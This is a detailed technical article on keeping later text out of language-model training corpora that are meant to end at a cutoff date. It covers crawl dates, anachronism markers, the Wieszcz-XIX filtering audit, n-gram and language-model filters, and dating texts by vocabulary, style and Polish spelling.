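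Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) relied on crawl dates in *DatedGPT*. They trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. They took the text from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of pages from the public archive Common Crawl. They note that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but this does no harm, since the aim is only to exclude later text. The method can't reach back before the crawls, so a model for 1999 has to rely on some other date.

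The PIT models use the closely related FineWeb collection. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* calls FineWeb's dates publication timestamps, but *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) explains that they show when a crawler collected each page. The mistake doesn't matter for a back-test, because a crawl date is never earlier than the text, but a linguist might date a 1990s word to 2015 because of it.

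*SciTBERT* (2026), a series of models for scientific papers and patents from 2013 to 2025, dates each text by the latest time that someone could have produced it. It also builds a new tokenizer for every year. A tokenizer divides text into tokens from a fixed list. If that list were made from later text, it could include names that did not yet exist, and filtering the training documents by date would not remove those names from the list.

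The practical effect of lookahead bias depends on the task. Yan and colleagues had models rate news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When they rated each year's headlines with the model for the previous year, a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 33.0 basis points, about 17% more.

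They also report a larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which measures how well the difference between the two models' ratings predicts returns. This probably overstates the bias, because a second model's rating of a headline usually adds some information even if neither model was trained on later text. He and colleagues likewise found the bias modest in a similar test, where their models did about as well as a much larger Llama model trained on later text.

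Rating a headline mostly requires understanding it, so remembering the outcome adds little. Lookahead bias is a greater risk when a model can recall the answer. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa found it when a model predicted election winners from the candidates' biographies.

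## Finding later text by its words and the years it mentions

When a document's recorded date is wrong or missing, a corpus builder can look for evidence in the text itself. A text cannot be older than the latest thing it mentions. If an article recorded as 1905 discusses the Treaty of Versailles, it dates from 1919 or later. Early words and references don't prove that a passage is early, because people keep writing about the past. A late word or reference also dates only the passage that contains it, since a footnote citing a 1948 book may have been added to a much older novel.

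### The Donation of Constantine

Historians used this principle long before computers. In the decree known as the Donation of Constantine, the Roman emperor Constantine supposedly gave Rome, Italy and the western provinces to Sylvester I, pope from 314 to 336. Almost everyone accepted the decree as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth. In 1440, the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla argued in the *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* that its Latin was wrong for the fourth century. For example, the decree mentions "satraps" among Constantine's officials, but Romans used that word for Persian governors.

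Christopher Coleman, who translated the treatise in 1922, credits Valla with the first effective use of changes in word meaning to expose a forgery. Nicholas of Cusa had made some of the same arguments about seven years before Valla. Later scholars used the language to date the forgery. The decree calls a military standard *banda* instead of *vexillum*, and one passage closely resembles a letter that Pope Paul I wrote in 757. Coleman therefore considers Paul's papacy (757–767) the most probable date. Such wording gives only the earliest possible date, so the latest has to come from other evidence, such as the ninth-century writers who refer to the decree.

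A program can misdate a text badly if it relies on the wrong detail. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a model on Chinese text composed before 1840, but the available collections had no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, although any book can name a dynasty from centuries earlier. The program also mistook surnames for dynasties, assigning the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty (502–557). The resulting training text named the Guangxu reign (1875–1908) 2,633 times.

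### First attestations and new meanings

To search for late words automatically, a builder needs to know when each word came into use. Historical dictionaries such as the *Oxford English Dictionary* give a first attestation, but this is only the earliest use anyone has found so far. People often say a new word before anyone prints it, and it may be rare in print for years. Suppose one newspaper issue in 100,000 contains a new word. A lexicographer who searches 10,000 issues has about a 10% chance of finding it, while one who searches a million is almost certain to. Lexicographers therefore keep moving first attestations earlier as libraries digitise more text.

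A builder can allow for this by choosing words that appeared well after the cutoff. "Television" is a poor marker for a corpus that ends in 1930, because writers were using it by about 1900. "Transistor", from 1948, is much safer. But a list of such words will miss most text from the 1930s, so it also needs names such as "Gestapo", from 1933. Checking the list against a large collection can mislead the builder if the collection has wrong dates. A builder who trusted the Google Books dates described earlier might have dropped "Internet", even though it is a good marker.

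Old words with new meanings are harder to detect. In 1900 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, "broadcast" described a way of sowing seed, and a "tank" held water. A program that only matches strings of letters can't tell these meanings from the modern ones. It would also have missed the anachronistic use of "satraps" that Valla noticed, because the word itself was old.

Late phrases can also be made up entirely of old words. Each word in *druga wojna światowa*, Polish for "Second World War", was ordinary in 1900. When Kocur tested a model trained on Wieszcz-XIX, the phrase scored only 0.73 bits per byte, against 8.17 for NKWD, the name of Stalin's secret police. A marker list therefore needs phrases as well as single words.

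### Measuring how common a phrase was

A program can measure how common a phrase was, rather than whether it existed. In *Making Downton more traditional* (2012), the historian Ben Schmidt did this for the second season of *Downton Abbey*, a modern television drama set during the First World War. He looked up every two-word phrase from the scripts in Google's Ngram database, which counts phrases in Google Books by year.

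The search found 34 phrases that appeared in no English book from 1912 to 1921, including "realistic prospect" and "pansystolic murmur". Another 26, such as "black market", did appear but were at least 100 times as common in modern books. A further 260 were at least 10 times as common. Many of these 260 were possible in 1917, but Schmidt doubted that people would have used them all together. Languagehat's *PROCHRONISMS* quotes Schmidt, who counts a word as an anachronism if it is "extraordinarily unlikely that a person would have used" it at the time, even if using it was not impossible.

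Phrase frequencies can also reveal modern writing that contains no late words. In one modern work set in 1917, the characters say "I must" three times as often as "I need to", while books from that time used "I must" 300 times as often. The characters' ratio is clearly wrong for the period, even though a single "I need to" would not be an anachronism.

A corpus builder who used this method would need to allow for several kinds of false alarm:

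- **Chance.** The 34 missing phrases include "want grandchildren" and "unicorn if", which are merely unusual combinations. In *Anachronism patterns suggest there's nothing special about words* (2013), Schmidt counted about 3,200 different word pairs in each episode. If one ordinary pair in 1,000 were missing from the database by chance, each episode would produce about three false alarms, and a long novel would produce dozens.

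- **Spelling.** "Anyone" looks modern because older books often printed "any one".

- **Ordinary change.** In any period, many phrases in use are on their way to becoming more common. More than a third of the dialogue in a Marx Brothers film was more common when Schmidt wrote than in 1933. For *Downton Abbey* the share was about half. The share for a suspect text is therefore only informative beside the share for genuine texts from the same period.

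The database also relies on Google's dates. A few misdated books are enough to put a modern phrase in the 1910s, so the test for missing phrases will fail to flag some anachronisms. Such errors affect the ratios less.

### The Wieszcz-XIX audit

Kocur gives the fullest published account of filtering by words and years, for a corpus meant to end in 1918. The first step was to test the list of markers on the corpus, which showed that some words that sound modern were common in the period. *Telefon* occurs in 72,719 of the original 298,102 documents and *aeroplan* in 6,391.

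Kocur then read the contexts in which candidate markers occurred, and rejected more of them than went on the list:

- *stalin*, which was a surname in the press of 1914

- *czołg* (tank), *lotnisko* (airfield) and *samolot* (aeroplane), which were all in use by 1918

- *bolszewik* and *sowiet*, which appear in news from 1917 and 1918

- *polska rzeczpospolita ludowa* (Polish people's republic), which political agitators used in 1905–07, decades before the communist state of that name

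The last of these would probably have seemed safe to anyone who hadn't read the contexts, because the state clearly dates from after the cutoff. The program then applied four rules to each document. It counted the noisier kinds of evidence only if the document also had enough modern spelling, measured by the share of certain words written with *-cja* instead of the older *-cya*.

| Evidence | Examples | When the program excludes the document | Documents excluded |
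|---|---|---|---|
| Strong markers | *hitler*, *gestapo*, *nkwd*, *kołchoz* (collective farm), *faszyzm* | Always | 450 |
| Publishers' notices | "copyright", "all rights reserved" in Polish, *mikrofilm*, ISBNs | Always | 900 |
| Noisy markers | *internet*, *komputer*, words beginning *telewiz-*, web addresses | If the modern spelling share is at least 50% | 1,532 |
| Year phrases | "r. 1936", "w roku 1925" (in the year 1925) | With two late years if the share is at least 80%, or three if it is at least 20% | 525 |

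Modern words can be unreliable evidence of a page's date because scanning adds some of them, such as a library's web address on a genuine 1905 page. Searching for years only in phrases such as "in the year 1925" keeps a program from treating prices and page numbers as dates.

Other checks excluded 277 documents based on their catalogue entries in Wolne Lektury, 13 scans from lending collections, and 418 duplicates. Another 33 documents were excluded by hand, bringing the total to 3,733. Because some documents failed more than one check, the four rules in the table account for between 2,992 and 3,407 of these.

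The excluded documents made up 1.25% of the collection but 2.47% of its bytes, so they were about twice the average length. One reason may be that modern books are longer than newspaper issues, which make up most of the corpus. The rules also count matches without adjusting for length, so a long document has more chances to fail.

The rule for noisy markers excluded the most documents. It is also the easiest to doubt, because some Polish newspapers used the modern spelling long before 1918, and a genuine issue with a web address on its scan could meet both conditions. Kocur does not report how many of the excluded documents were legitimate.

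To find leaks that the rules had missed, Kocur read samples of documents that had come close to exclusion. The samples included 32 empty files and one real leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920. It mentioned two late years, but its modern spelling share was 68%, below the 80% required for exclusion. The remaining corpus necessarily contained no strong markers, because the program had removed every document that had one.

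### Genuine text that mentions later years

People often write about future years. Besides the 1908 loan that runs to 1968, Kocur found a 1911 act on canals with estimates from 1923 onwards and a humorous 1905 story set in 1953. Requiring a text to mention more late years before flagging it would not keep the loan document from being flagged, because a repayment table can list dozens. The surrounding words are more useful, since a reader can easily tell from "will be repaid" that 1968 was still in the future.

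Transcription errors are the other main cause of false alarms. The 1289 that became 1989 was in Orgelbrand's encyclopedia, and an encyclopedia has so many dates that a few such errors are almost certain. If a volume mentions 5,000 years and the transcription software turns one in 1,000 of them into a year after 1918, the program will find five late years, more than the rule requires. Kocur kept 249 documents with three or more late years but very little modern spelling, and published a list of them for review.

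A fairer test would compare the number of late years with the number of all years in the document. Five out of 5,000 are probably errors, but five out of ten are probably real. The pattern of years also helps distinguish real dates from misread ones. A text that really is from 1936 is likely to mention several years in the early 1930s and few or none after 1936. Misread years are more scattered, and some may be later than the scan itself.

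After the exclusions, the number of year phrases from each decade between the 1920s and the 1950s was 46–72% lower. Kocur read examples of the remaining phrases and judged that most were misread dates or genuine references to the future.

### How a document-level n-gram classifier works

A hand-made list contains only the markers its author thought of, but a classifier can learn markers from examples. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus with a "document-level n-gram-based anachronism classifier". An n-gram is a sequence of n words, so "the United Nations" is a 3-gram. A simple classifier of this kind works in four steps.

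1. The builder collects documents that are certainly from before the cutoff and others that are certainly from after it.

2. The program measures how often each n-gram occurs in the two sets. Its weight is log₂(frequency in late documents ÷ frequency in early documents). A phrase that is 32 times as common in the late set gets +5, one that is half as common gets −1, and one that is equally common gets 0. The program adds a small amount to every count so that a phrase missing from one set doesn't get an infinite weight.

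3. To score a new document, the program averages the weights of all its n-grams. A positive score means that the wording is more typical of the late set.

4. The builder chooses a threshold by scoring documents of known date that the program did not learn from. Documents above the threshold leave the corpus.

This method can combine thousands of weak clues, including ratios like the one Schmidt found between "I must" and "I need to". It depends heavily on its examples. If the early set is scanned newspapers and the late set is web pages, the program may learn to recognise OCR errors instead of dates. It would then flag a clean transcription of a Victorian novel and pass a badly scanned book from 1955. If wrong catalogue dates put late texts in the early set, the program would also learn to treat some late phrases as early.

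Text from just after the cutoff is especially hard to detect, because the language of 1933 is nearly the same as that of 1929. Names don't always identify it either. "President Roosevelt" was a common phrase before 1931 because of Theodore Roosevelt, and newspapers often wrote about Franklin Roosevelt when he ran for vice-president in 1920 and governed New York from 1929. These overlaps may help explain why talkie still learned about the New Deal. They can't explain why the 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

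Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the filter was imperfect and are developing more advanced classifiers. They do not disclose its training examples, n-gram length, scoring method, threshold or error rates, or how many documents it removed. Another builder could therefore copy the general idea but not reproduce the filter, and nobody can calculate from their account how much later text it left in the corpus.

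### Filters in other projects

Hla's filter for GPT-1900 mainly looks for physics, since the model's purpose was to attempt discoveries in physics. It removes a document that meets any of three conditions:

- It contains an unambiguous later term, such as "photon", "spacetime" or "transistor".

- It mentions years after 1900 at least five times.

- It contains at least three ambiguous terms, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation".

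The third condition is a sensible way to handle old words with new meanings. Before 1900, a lawyer could write about the quantum of damages, a biologist about nuclear division in cells, and an engineer about the radiation of heat. One such word is weak evidence, but all three together suggest modern physics. A general encyclopedia from that period could still fail the test by using all three words in separate articles.

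Unlike Kocur's rules, the filter can exclude a document for the years it mentions without other evidence, so a long repayment table from 1895 would be enough. Its most serious weakness is probably with physics texts from just after 1900. Einstein's 1905 paper on light discusses quanta and radiation, but the word "photon" did not become standard until the 1920s, and the atomic nucleus was still unknown. An early English article on the subject might therefore contain too few of the filter's terms to be excluded, even though it would be among the most damaging leaks for this model. mhla also says that the texts for the model's further training in physics were filtered for anachronisms.

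Smaller projects usually disclose less. davidfish-g's *bellechat* describes a model trained on 13.3 billion tokens from before 1914 and reports a contamination rate below 0.01% after a search for later terms. The project page does not list the terms or specify whether the rate refers to words or documents. At 0.01%, 1.3 million tokens would be contaminated. The rate also covers only text the search could detect, so the true rate could be much higher.

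Other builders rely mainly on dates. DGoettlich, one of Ranke-4B's developers, explains on Hacker News that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). Constantin also dropped every document without a year, but does not guarantee a strict 1900 cutoff for the small model. Constantin mentions that testing whether the model could rediscover Einstein's physics would need such a guarantee.

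The cleaning rules that Luo and colleagues describe for TypewriterLM do not include a search for mentions of later events. Searching for a short list of names might have caught the volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* that mentions Martin Luther King. It would be better to combine a word search, which can find late documents whose dates look certain, with strict date rules, which can exclude late documents that contain no modern words.

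### Language models as judges

A language model can use the context around a marker, which addresses the main weakness of word lists. It could identify 1968 as the end date of a 1908 loan, or a "computer" as a person. Several recent projects have used models this way, though mostly on short texts.

Liu used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to repair the Chinese corpus. The model received the title, category, length and first 160 characters of each of 9,643 books, and sorted the books into four groups: composed before 1840, composed later, modern critical edition, or impossible to date. None of the model's own writing entered the corpus. It received only about 0.1% of the books' text, which kept the cost low but meant that it could not detect late material further in.

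Liu therefore added word rules that searched the full text. They rejected any book with at least five late reign names or at least three citations of modern scholars, and any book from which the next cleaning step would delete at least 1,000 paragraphs. These rules removed only 50 of the books the model had accepted, but those books contained 51 million characters, compared with 69 million in the 409 books the model had labelled as late or as modern editions. The word search was worth adding, especially for very long works with modern notes throughout.

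A later search with different markers found more leaks. Liu's rules covered reign names from 1851 onwards, so they missed 14 dates from 1841 to 1850. They also missed closing notes from 1914 and 1921 that gave the year only by its place in the traditional 60-year cycle. One medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. At least four whole books may also be too late. These books make up 0.05% of the corpus, but Liu gives no total for the other leaks.

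In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 identified anachronisms in small batches of examples with 90.8% to 99.8% accuracy. But it tended to reject possible events that involved early use of a new technology. A model with this tendency might wrongly flag a 1912 article about experiments with television, which a historian of technology would want to keep.

Models can also filter search results for forecasting tests. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a Gemini model removed results that contained information from after the forecast date. Of the 1,377 results it kept, 21 (1.5%) were leaks. The share of all leaks that the filter missed also depends on how many it removed. The model also wrongly flagged some pages, including one describing typical June weather, which it mistook for a report on June 2025.

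The instructions matter as much as the choice of model. El Lahib and colleagues told their judge to look for later events and names, and for later revelations about earlier events. For example, Britain's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park took place in the 1940s but became widely known only in the 1970s. A word list could easily miss a modern account of it, because the names and places all existed at the time. But under the same instructions, the judge gives the lowest score, 0, to text with no later information and to text whose later information is irrelevant to the forecasting question. A corpus builder would need to change this, because irrelevant later information is still leakage.

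Running a large model over a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens may be too expensive. A cheaper method is to run a word filter first and give the model only the sentences that triggered it. This can keep legitimate documents that the filter flagged by mistake, but it can't find leaks that the filter missed.

### What a filter removes and leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has a million documents and 1% of them, or 10,000, are leaks. A filter with a sensitivity of 90% catches 9,000 and misses 1,000. If its false-alarm rate is 2%, it also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 legitimate documents. Only 31% of the 28,800 flagged documents are leaks. If the builder deletes them all, the 1,000 missed leaks make up 0.10% of the remaining 971,200 documents.

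Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more leaks through. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described. The other two show invented but plausible results for a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Documents flagged | Share of flags that are right | Leaks left | Leaks as a share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 8,980 | 78% | 3,000 | 0.30% |
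| Middle | 90% | 2% | 28,800 | 31% | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Low | 98% | 15% | 158,300 | 6% | 200 | 0.02% |

For a vintage model meant for conversation, the high threshold may be good enough. A test like the one Hassabis proposed would justify the low threshold, even though it discards nearly 150,000 legitimate documents. Among legitimate documents, a filter for modern words is most likely to discard writing about new technology and predictions of the future, so the corpus would lose much of the period's most forward-looking text.

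Checking the flagged documents can recover most of the legitimate ones that were lost. If a reader, human or machine, judges 95% of the 28,800 documents correctly, the corpus gets back 18,810 legitimate documents, but also 450 leaks. It then contains 1,450 leaks, or 0.15% of the corpus, and is missing 990 legitimate documents. At two minutes per document, a person would need 960 hours.

A second word filter is likely to miss many of the same leaks as the first, because the leaks that a word filter misses tend to contain few modern words, as a 1950 essay on Shakespeare might. If the second filter also caught 90% of leaks and its errors were independent of the first filter's, it would reduce the 1,000 remaining leaks to 100. With overlapping errors, more would remain. A check on a different kind of evidence, such as the title page, would probably catch more of them than a second word filter.

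### Scoring documents or passages

These calculations treat each document as either leaked or legitimate, but many leaks are only a small part of a book. Suppose a filter scores documents by averaging the weights of their n-grams and flags any score above 0. A 150,000-word Victorian novel averages −0.2, except for a 50-word footnote from 1950 that averages +2.

| Text that the filter scores | Words in the footnote | Average score | Result |
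|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 50 of 150,000 | −0.199 | Kept |
| Passage of 1,000 words | 50 of 1,000 | −0.09 | Kept |
| Passage of 500 words | 50 of 500 | +0.02 | Barely flagged |
| Passage of 200 words | 50 of 200 | +0.35 | Flagged |

The footnote barely changes the whole book's score. Even a 3,000-word introduction with the same average as the footnote would raise it only to −0.156.

Rules based on single markers do not have this problem, because one match is enough to flag a book of any length. But they can exclude too much text. Kocur's rule excludes an entire novel if an editor's footnote mentions the Gestapo.

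Dividing a book into passages solves both problems but creates more chances for error. The novel has 750 passages of 200 words. If the filter wrongly flags one legitimate passage in 1,000, about 53% of entirely legitimate novels of this length will have at least one false alarm. To keep that figure at 2%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one passage in 37,000. Such a low rate is harder to reach with short passages, because a few unusual phrases change an average over 200 words more than an average over 150,000.

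The builder loses much less legitimate text by deleting only the flagged passages. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 then removes 0.1% of it. Liu similarly deleted individual paragraphs with late markers from otherwise acceptable books. This removed 2.1 million characters, or 0.16% of the text, from 797 books. The deletions leave gaps, but these matter little in a training corpus of this size.

The passages should overlap, so that a footnote on the boundary between two passages isn't diluted in both. The builder should also check where the flagged passages occur before deleting them. If they are all at the front of the book or the bottoms of pages, they were probably added later. If they are spread through the main text, the whole book is probably late, and deleting only the flagged passages would remove the evidence and leave the rest of the book in the corpus.

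## Estimating when a document was written from its language and style

A 1950 essay on Shakespeare might contain no word or year that a filter could catch, but its style would still be typical of 1950. Ordinary words and phrases become more or less common over the decades, and a program can use these changes to estimate a text's date. The estimates can expose a text written many decades after a corpus's cutoff date, but they are too rough to separate a text of 1929 from one of 1933.

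### A word model for each period

A simple way to date a document is to build a word model for each period, which is a table showing how often each word occurs in text known to be from that period. The program compares the undated document with every table and assigns it to the period that fits best. To measure the fit, de Jong, Rode and Hiemstra (2005), in *Temporal Language Models for the Disclosure of Historical Text*, used a normalised log-likelihood ratio:

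score(period) = Σ P(w | document) × log₂ [P(w | period) ÷ P(w | all)]

The sum covers every word w in the document. P(w | document) is that word's share of the document, P(w | period) its share of the text from one period, and P(w | all) its share of the whole dated collection.

Suppose a program counts only three words, and an undated article contains "the" 80 times, "upon" 10 times and "wireless" 10 times. The table gives invented frequencies per million words, each followed by the logarithm of its ratio to the word's frequency in all periods.

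| Word | Share of the article | All periods | 1890s | 1920s | 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.8 | 60,000 | 60,000 (0) | 60,000 (0) | 60,000 (0) |
| upon | 0.1 | 400 | 800 (+1) | 300 (−0.42) | 100 (−2) |
| wireless | 0.1 | 16 | 1 (−4) | 32 (+1) | 15 (−0.09) |
| **Score** | | | **−0.30** | **+0.06** | **−0.21** |

"Upon" is evidence for the 1890s, but "wireless" was so rare then that the 1920s score highest. Dividing by each word's frequency in all text keeps "the" from affecting the result, since it is equally common in every period. As with the n-gram classifier, the program has to give a small frequency to any word missing from a period's table, or a single unusual word could rule out the right period.

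Other early programs used similar comparisons. According to *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026), Kumar and colleagues reduced the median error from 50 years to 23 in 2011 with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the more two sets of word frequencies differ. If the program measures the divergence of each period from the document, the period with the lowest divergence also has the highest score in de Jong's formula. Gains in accuracy therefore have to come from something other than the choice between these two measures, such as better training text or better treatment of rare words.

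A language model can replace the table of words and account for word order and context. Fittschen and colleagues trained five small models from scratch, each on 10 million tokens from one period between 1750 and 1940. Each model predicted unseen text best when it came from the model's own period, and its predictions became steadily worse for text from further before or after it. The word "station" separates the models because it became much less surprising in the model for 1820–1850, when railways were spreading.

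They also further trained a much larger modern model on the same five sets of text. The resulting versions predicted the text better overall, but those for the later periods had a much smaller advantage on text from their own period. A builder who wants to date documents may therefore do better with small models trained only on period text, even though they write less fluently.

### Later methods and their accuracy

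Researchers soon added other clues. The survey *It's High Time* (2025) describes an early program that used regular cycles in word use. In 2012 Nathanael Chambers used time expressions in news articles, because a reporter who describes what has happened "since 1999" must be writing in 1999 or later. NeuralDater, a neural network from 2018, combined such expressions with the grammar of each sentence. These clues are most useful for news, which often mentions recent dates. For a novel, they would add little to a search for years after the corpus's cutoff date.

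A 2015 competition at SemEval, a regular series of language-processing contests, used British magazine text from 1700 to 2010. *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* reports a best accuracy of 73.3% for the competition, using 50-year periods. When researchers compared four kinds of evidence separately, the years mentioned in a text gave the most precise results.

More recent programs also allow for changes in word meaning. For example, the Chinese word 走 once meant "flee" and now usually means "walk". Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Aware Language Modeling for Historical Text Dating*, argued that earlier language models mostly ignored such changes. Wang, Liang and Ren (2025), in *Temporal-Aware Soft Prompt Tuning for Automatic Text Dating*, trained a model to separate the parts of a word's meaning that change from those that stay the same. When they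 removed the component that learns changing meanings, the model's score on English scientific papers fell from 61 to 30 out of 100.

| Program | Texts | Periods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2015 result | British magazine text, 1700–2010 | 50 years | 73.3% correct |
| Ren and colleagues, as retested by Wang and colleagues | Royal Society papers, 1660–1880 | 20 years | 59.8% correct |
| Wang and colleagues | The same papers | 20 years | 63.0% correct, 92.3% within one period |
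| Wang and colleagues | Twenty-Four Histories of China | 12 dynasties | 90.3% correct |

The last result is the least relevant to a corpus builder, although it looks the best. The Twenty-Four Histories are official histories of Chinese dynasties, with an average of only two for each of the 12 periods. If passages from one history appear in both the training and the test text, the program can date a passage from the names and events in that history without learning anything about the language of the period. The Royal Society result is more informative because the periods are short and the subject is always science.

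### Language models asked to date a text

Another option is to ask a general language model when a passage was written. In *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Raihan and Zampieri (2026) did this with seven models from 2024. One test used British English from 1710 to 1920, divided into three 70-year periods. They measured F1, which balances missed texts against wrongly included ones and has a perfect score of 1.

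| Program | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five examples | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, with five examples | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Best small open model, with five examples | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Older classifier based on word counts | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The classifier based on word counts beat every language model when given only 10 tokens, but the large models were clearly better with 100. However, some of the texts came from Project Gutenberg, and Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that the models may have seen the test material in training. One of their sample prompts quotes the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which almost any large model could date from memory. The models could do much worse on an obscure pamphlet.

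Wang and colleagues also tested small open models, which did very badly. On the Royal Society papers, the best was right 20% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.03% of the time. Random guessing among 11 periods would be right about 9% of the time, so Llama probably failed to answer in the required form, in which case its score doesn't measure how well it recognises old language.

Asking a model to date a work from its title and author tests its memory even more directly. Fittschen and colleagues did this for Project Gutenberg books, and GPT-4o's answer was within a year for 82% of 1,054 works. This figure is somewhat generous, because they rechecked by hand only the works that GPT-4o seemed to get wrong, and then accepted either date. The method is cheap and could fill in missing dates for well-known books, but it can't show whether a particular file contains an introduction from 1950.

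Newer models would probably date passages better than 2024 models. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked recent reasoning models to write answers in the style of a given period, then showed each model its own poor answers beside genuine historical ones. The models picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time, so they recognise period writing better than they produce it.

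### Dating by style

Word models can misdate a text because of its subject. They may date an article about railways later than a sermon from the same week. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, reduces this problem by measuring features that appear in writing on any subject. The features most often measured are function words such as "of", "upon" and "which", along with sentence length, grammar and spelling.

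Scholars developed stylistic dating largely to put Plato's dialogues in order. Their one fixed point was Aristotle's statement that the *Laws* was later than the *Republic*. In 1867 Lewis Campbell found that the *Sophist* and the *Statesman* share an unusual amount of rare vocabulary with the *Laws* and two other dialogues. In 1881 Wilhelm Dittenberger counted small particles and phrases of agreement, some of which Plato used in only part of the dialogues. Later scholars examined how carefully Plato avoided following a word that ends in a vowel with one that begins with a vowel. These unrelated features indicated much the same late group of six dialogues. Most scholars now accept this group but still disagree about the order of the earlier dialogues.

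Plato's dialogues are unusually easy to date because they share one author and one form, and scholars only needed to put them in order. A program that dates documents for a corpus today has to estimate the year each was written, across thousands of authors and often from evidence that a reader would not notice. *Chronologic* gives the example of an 1888 medical textbook, which says "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". In a modern model's output, the heartbeat is instead the "primary driver" of blood flow. Both words existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960.

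Underwood and colleagues trained a small language model to date passages of text, using 66,000 passages from 4,325 texts from 1700–2020. They tried to keep the mix of genres similar over time, and never put the same author in both the training and test sets. The model gives each passage a probability for every decade, which is more useful than a single year because it shows when the evidence is weak.

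For passages from 1831–1930, the program's error was 16.7 years, measured by the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole spread of predicted probabilities with the true date. This score is smaller than the standard deviation of the errors, which would be 16.7 × √π, or about 30 years, if the errors were normally distributed and the predicted spread was accurate. The passages were short, however, and a book provides much more evidence.

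Using more text reduces the dating error only up to a point. Suppose the 30-year error combines a 12-year part that comes from a book's author and genre and is the same throughout the book, and a 27.5-year part that varies from passage to passage. Averaging 100 passages would reduce the varying part to less than 3 years, but the total error would still be about 12 years, and another thousand passages by the same author would barely change it.

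### What misleads an estimate

Genre is a major source of the error that averaging can't remove. Lawyers reuse old set phrases, so a statute from 1920 may resemble one from 1820 more than it resembles a novel from 1920. The mix of genres in the training text also affects the estimates. If most of a program's training text from the 1820s is sermons and most from the 1920s is fiction, the program will tend to date any sermon too early.

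An author's age can also shift the estimate. A judge who was 75 in 1935 learned to write in the 1860s and probably kept many habits from that time. His or her memoirs might look decades older than a student's newspaper column from the same week. If a corpus ends in 1930, work that elderly authors wrote after the cutoff is therefore especially hard to detect.

Some writers deliberately imitate an earlier period. A historical novel from 1955 may be full of "thee" and "thou", and a program that relies on such words will date it too early. Imitators tend to overdo the old style, which can make the imitation easier to spot. A program trained on many features might detect pronouns typical of 1700 in sentences typical of 1950, and give a wide spread of dates instead of a confident wrong one.

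Modernised spelling causes the opposite error. A novel of 1860 can look late throughout if a publisher or transcription software has updated its spelling.

A reprint that keeps the original wording and spelling should get an early estimate, whatever its printing date. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) makes a similar point about ancient Greek papyri. A program that reads only the text of a first-century copy of Homer would date Homer's language, not the copy. The study therefore limits its dating test to documents such as letters and contracts, whose text is usually as old as the papyrus. For a date-bounded corpus, dating the language is usually an advantage. In a 1950 reprint of an 1851 novel, the novel would get an estimate near 1851, while a new introduction, if scored separately, would get a much later one.

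### The Polish -cja spelling

Spelling seems to be strong evidence of a document's date when its language has had an official spelling reform. In Polish, rules issued in 1918 made *komisja* (commission) the only standard form, replacing the older *komisya*. In the audit, Kocur measured the modern spelling share, which is 0.75 for a document with 30 words like *komisja* and 10 like *komisya*.

| Text | Share with the modern spelling |
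|---|---|
| Confirmed leaks | 0.88–1.00 |
| *Dziennik Polski*, a Lwów newspaper, before 1919 | 0.98 |
| *Kurjer Warszawski*, a Warsaw newspaper, before 1919 | 0.96 |
| *Gazeta Lwowska*, a Lwów newspaper, before 1919 | 0.05 |
| All print from the Russian Empire | 0.52 |
| All print from Austria-Hungary | 0.24 |
| All print from the German Empire | 0.07 |

The leaks all have a high share, but so do many genuine newspapers. *Gazeta Lwowska* and *Dziennik Polski* came from the same city in the same period but followed nearly opposite practices. A filter that excluded every document with a share above 0.88 would remove the confirmed leaks and most of *Dziennik Polski*.

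A high share of modern spellings is weak evidence that a document is a leak. Among the larger periodicals, those that used the modern spelling more than 90% of the time supply 18% of the words counted. Suppose, then, that 18% of legitimate documents have a high share, that every leak does, and that 1% of documents are leaks. A high share then raises the chance that a document is a leak from 1% to only about 5%. This is why Kocur used the share only to support other evidence.

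A low share is more informative, because standard Polish print soon stopped using the older spelling. If a document with a share of 0.05 seems to mention 1989, a misread digit is more likely than a late date. But one genuine leak, the 1920 pamphlet described earlier, had a share of only 0.68, so text from just after the reform can fall between the two extremes.

The share would be stronger evidence if a builder compared each issue with others of the same newspaper. A value of 0.95 is normal for *Dziennik Polski* but would be very strange for *Gazeta Lwowska*. Comparing issues with the average for their city and decade works less well, because that average can change sharply when one newspaper closes. Kocur found that a single title typically supplied almost half of the words counted for a given city and decade.

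### Period prose and imitations

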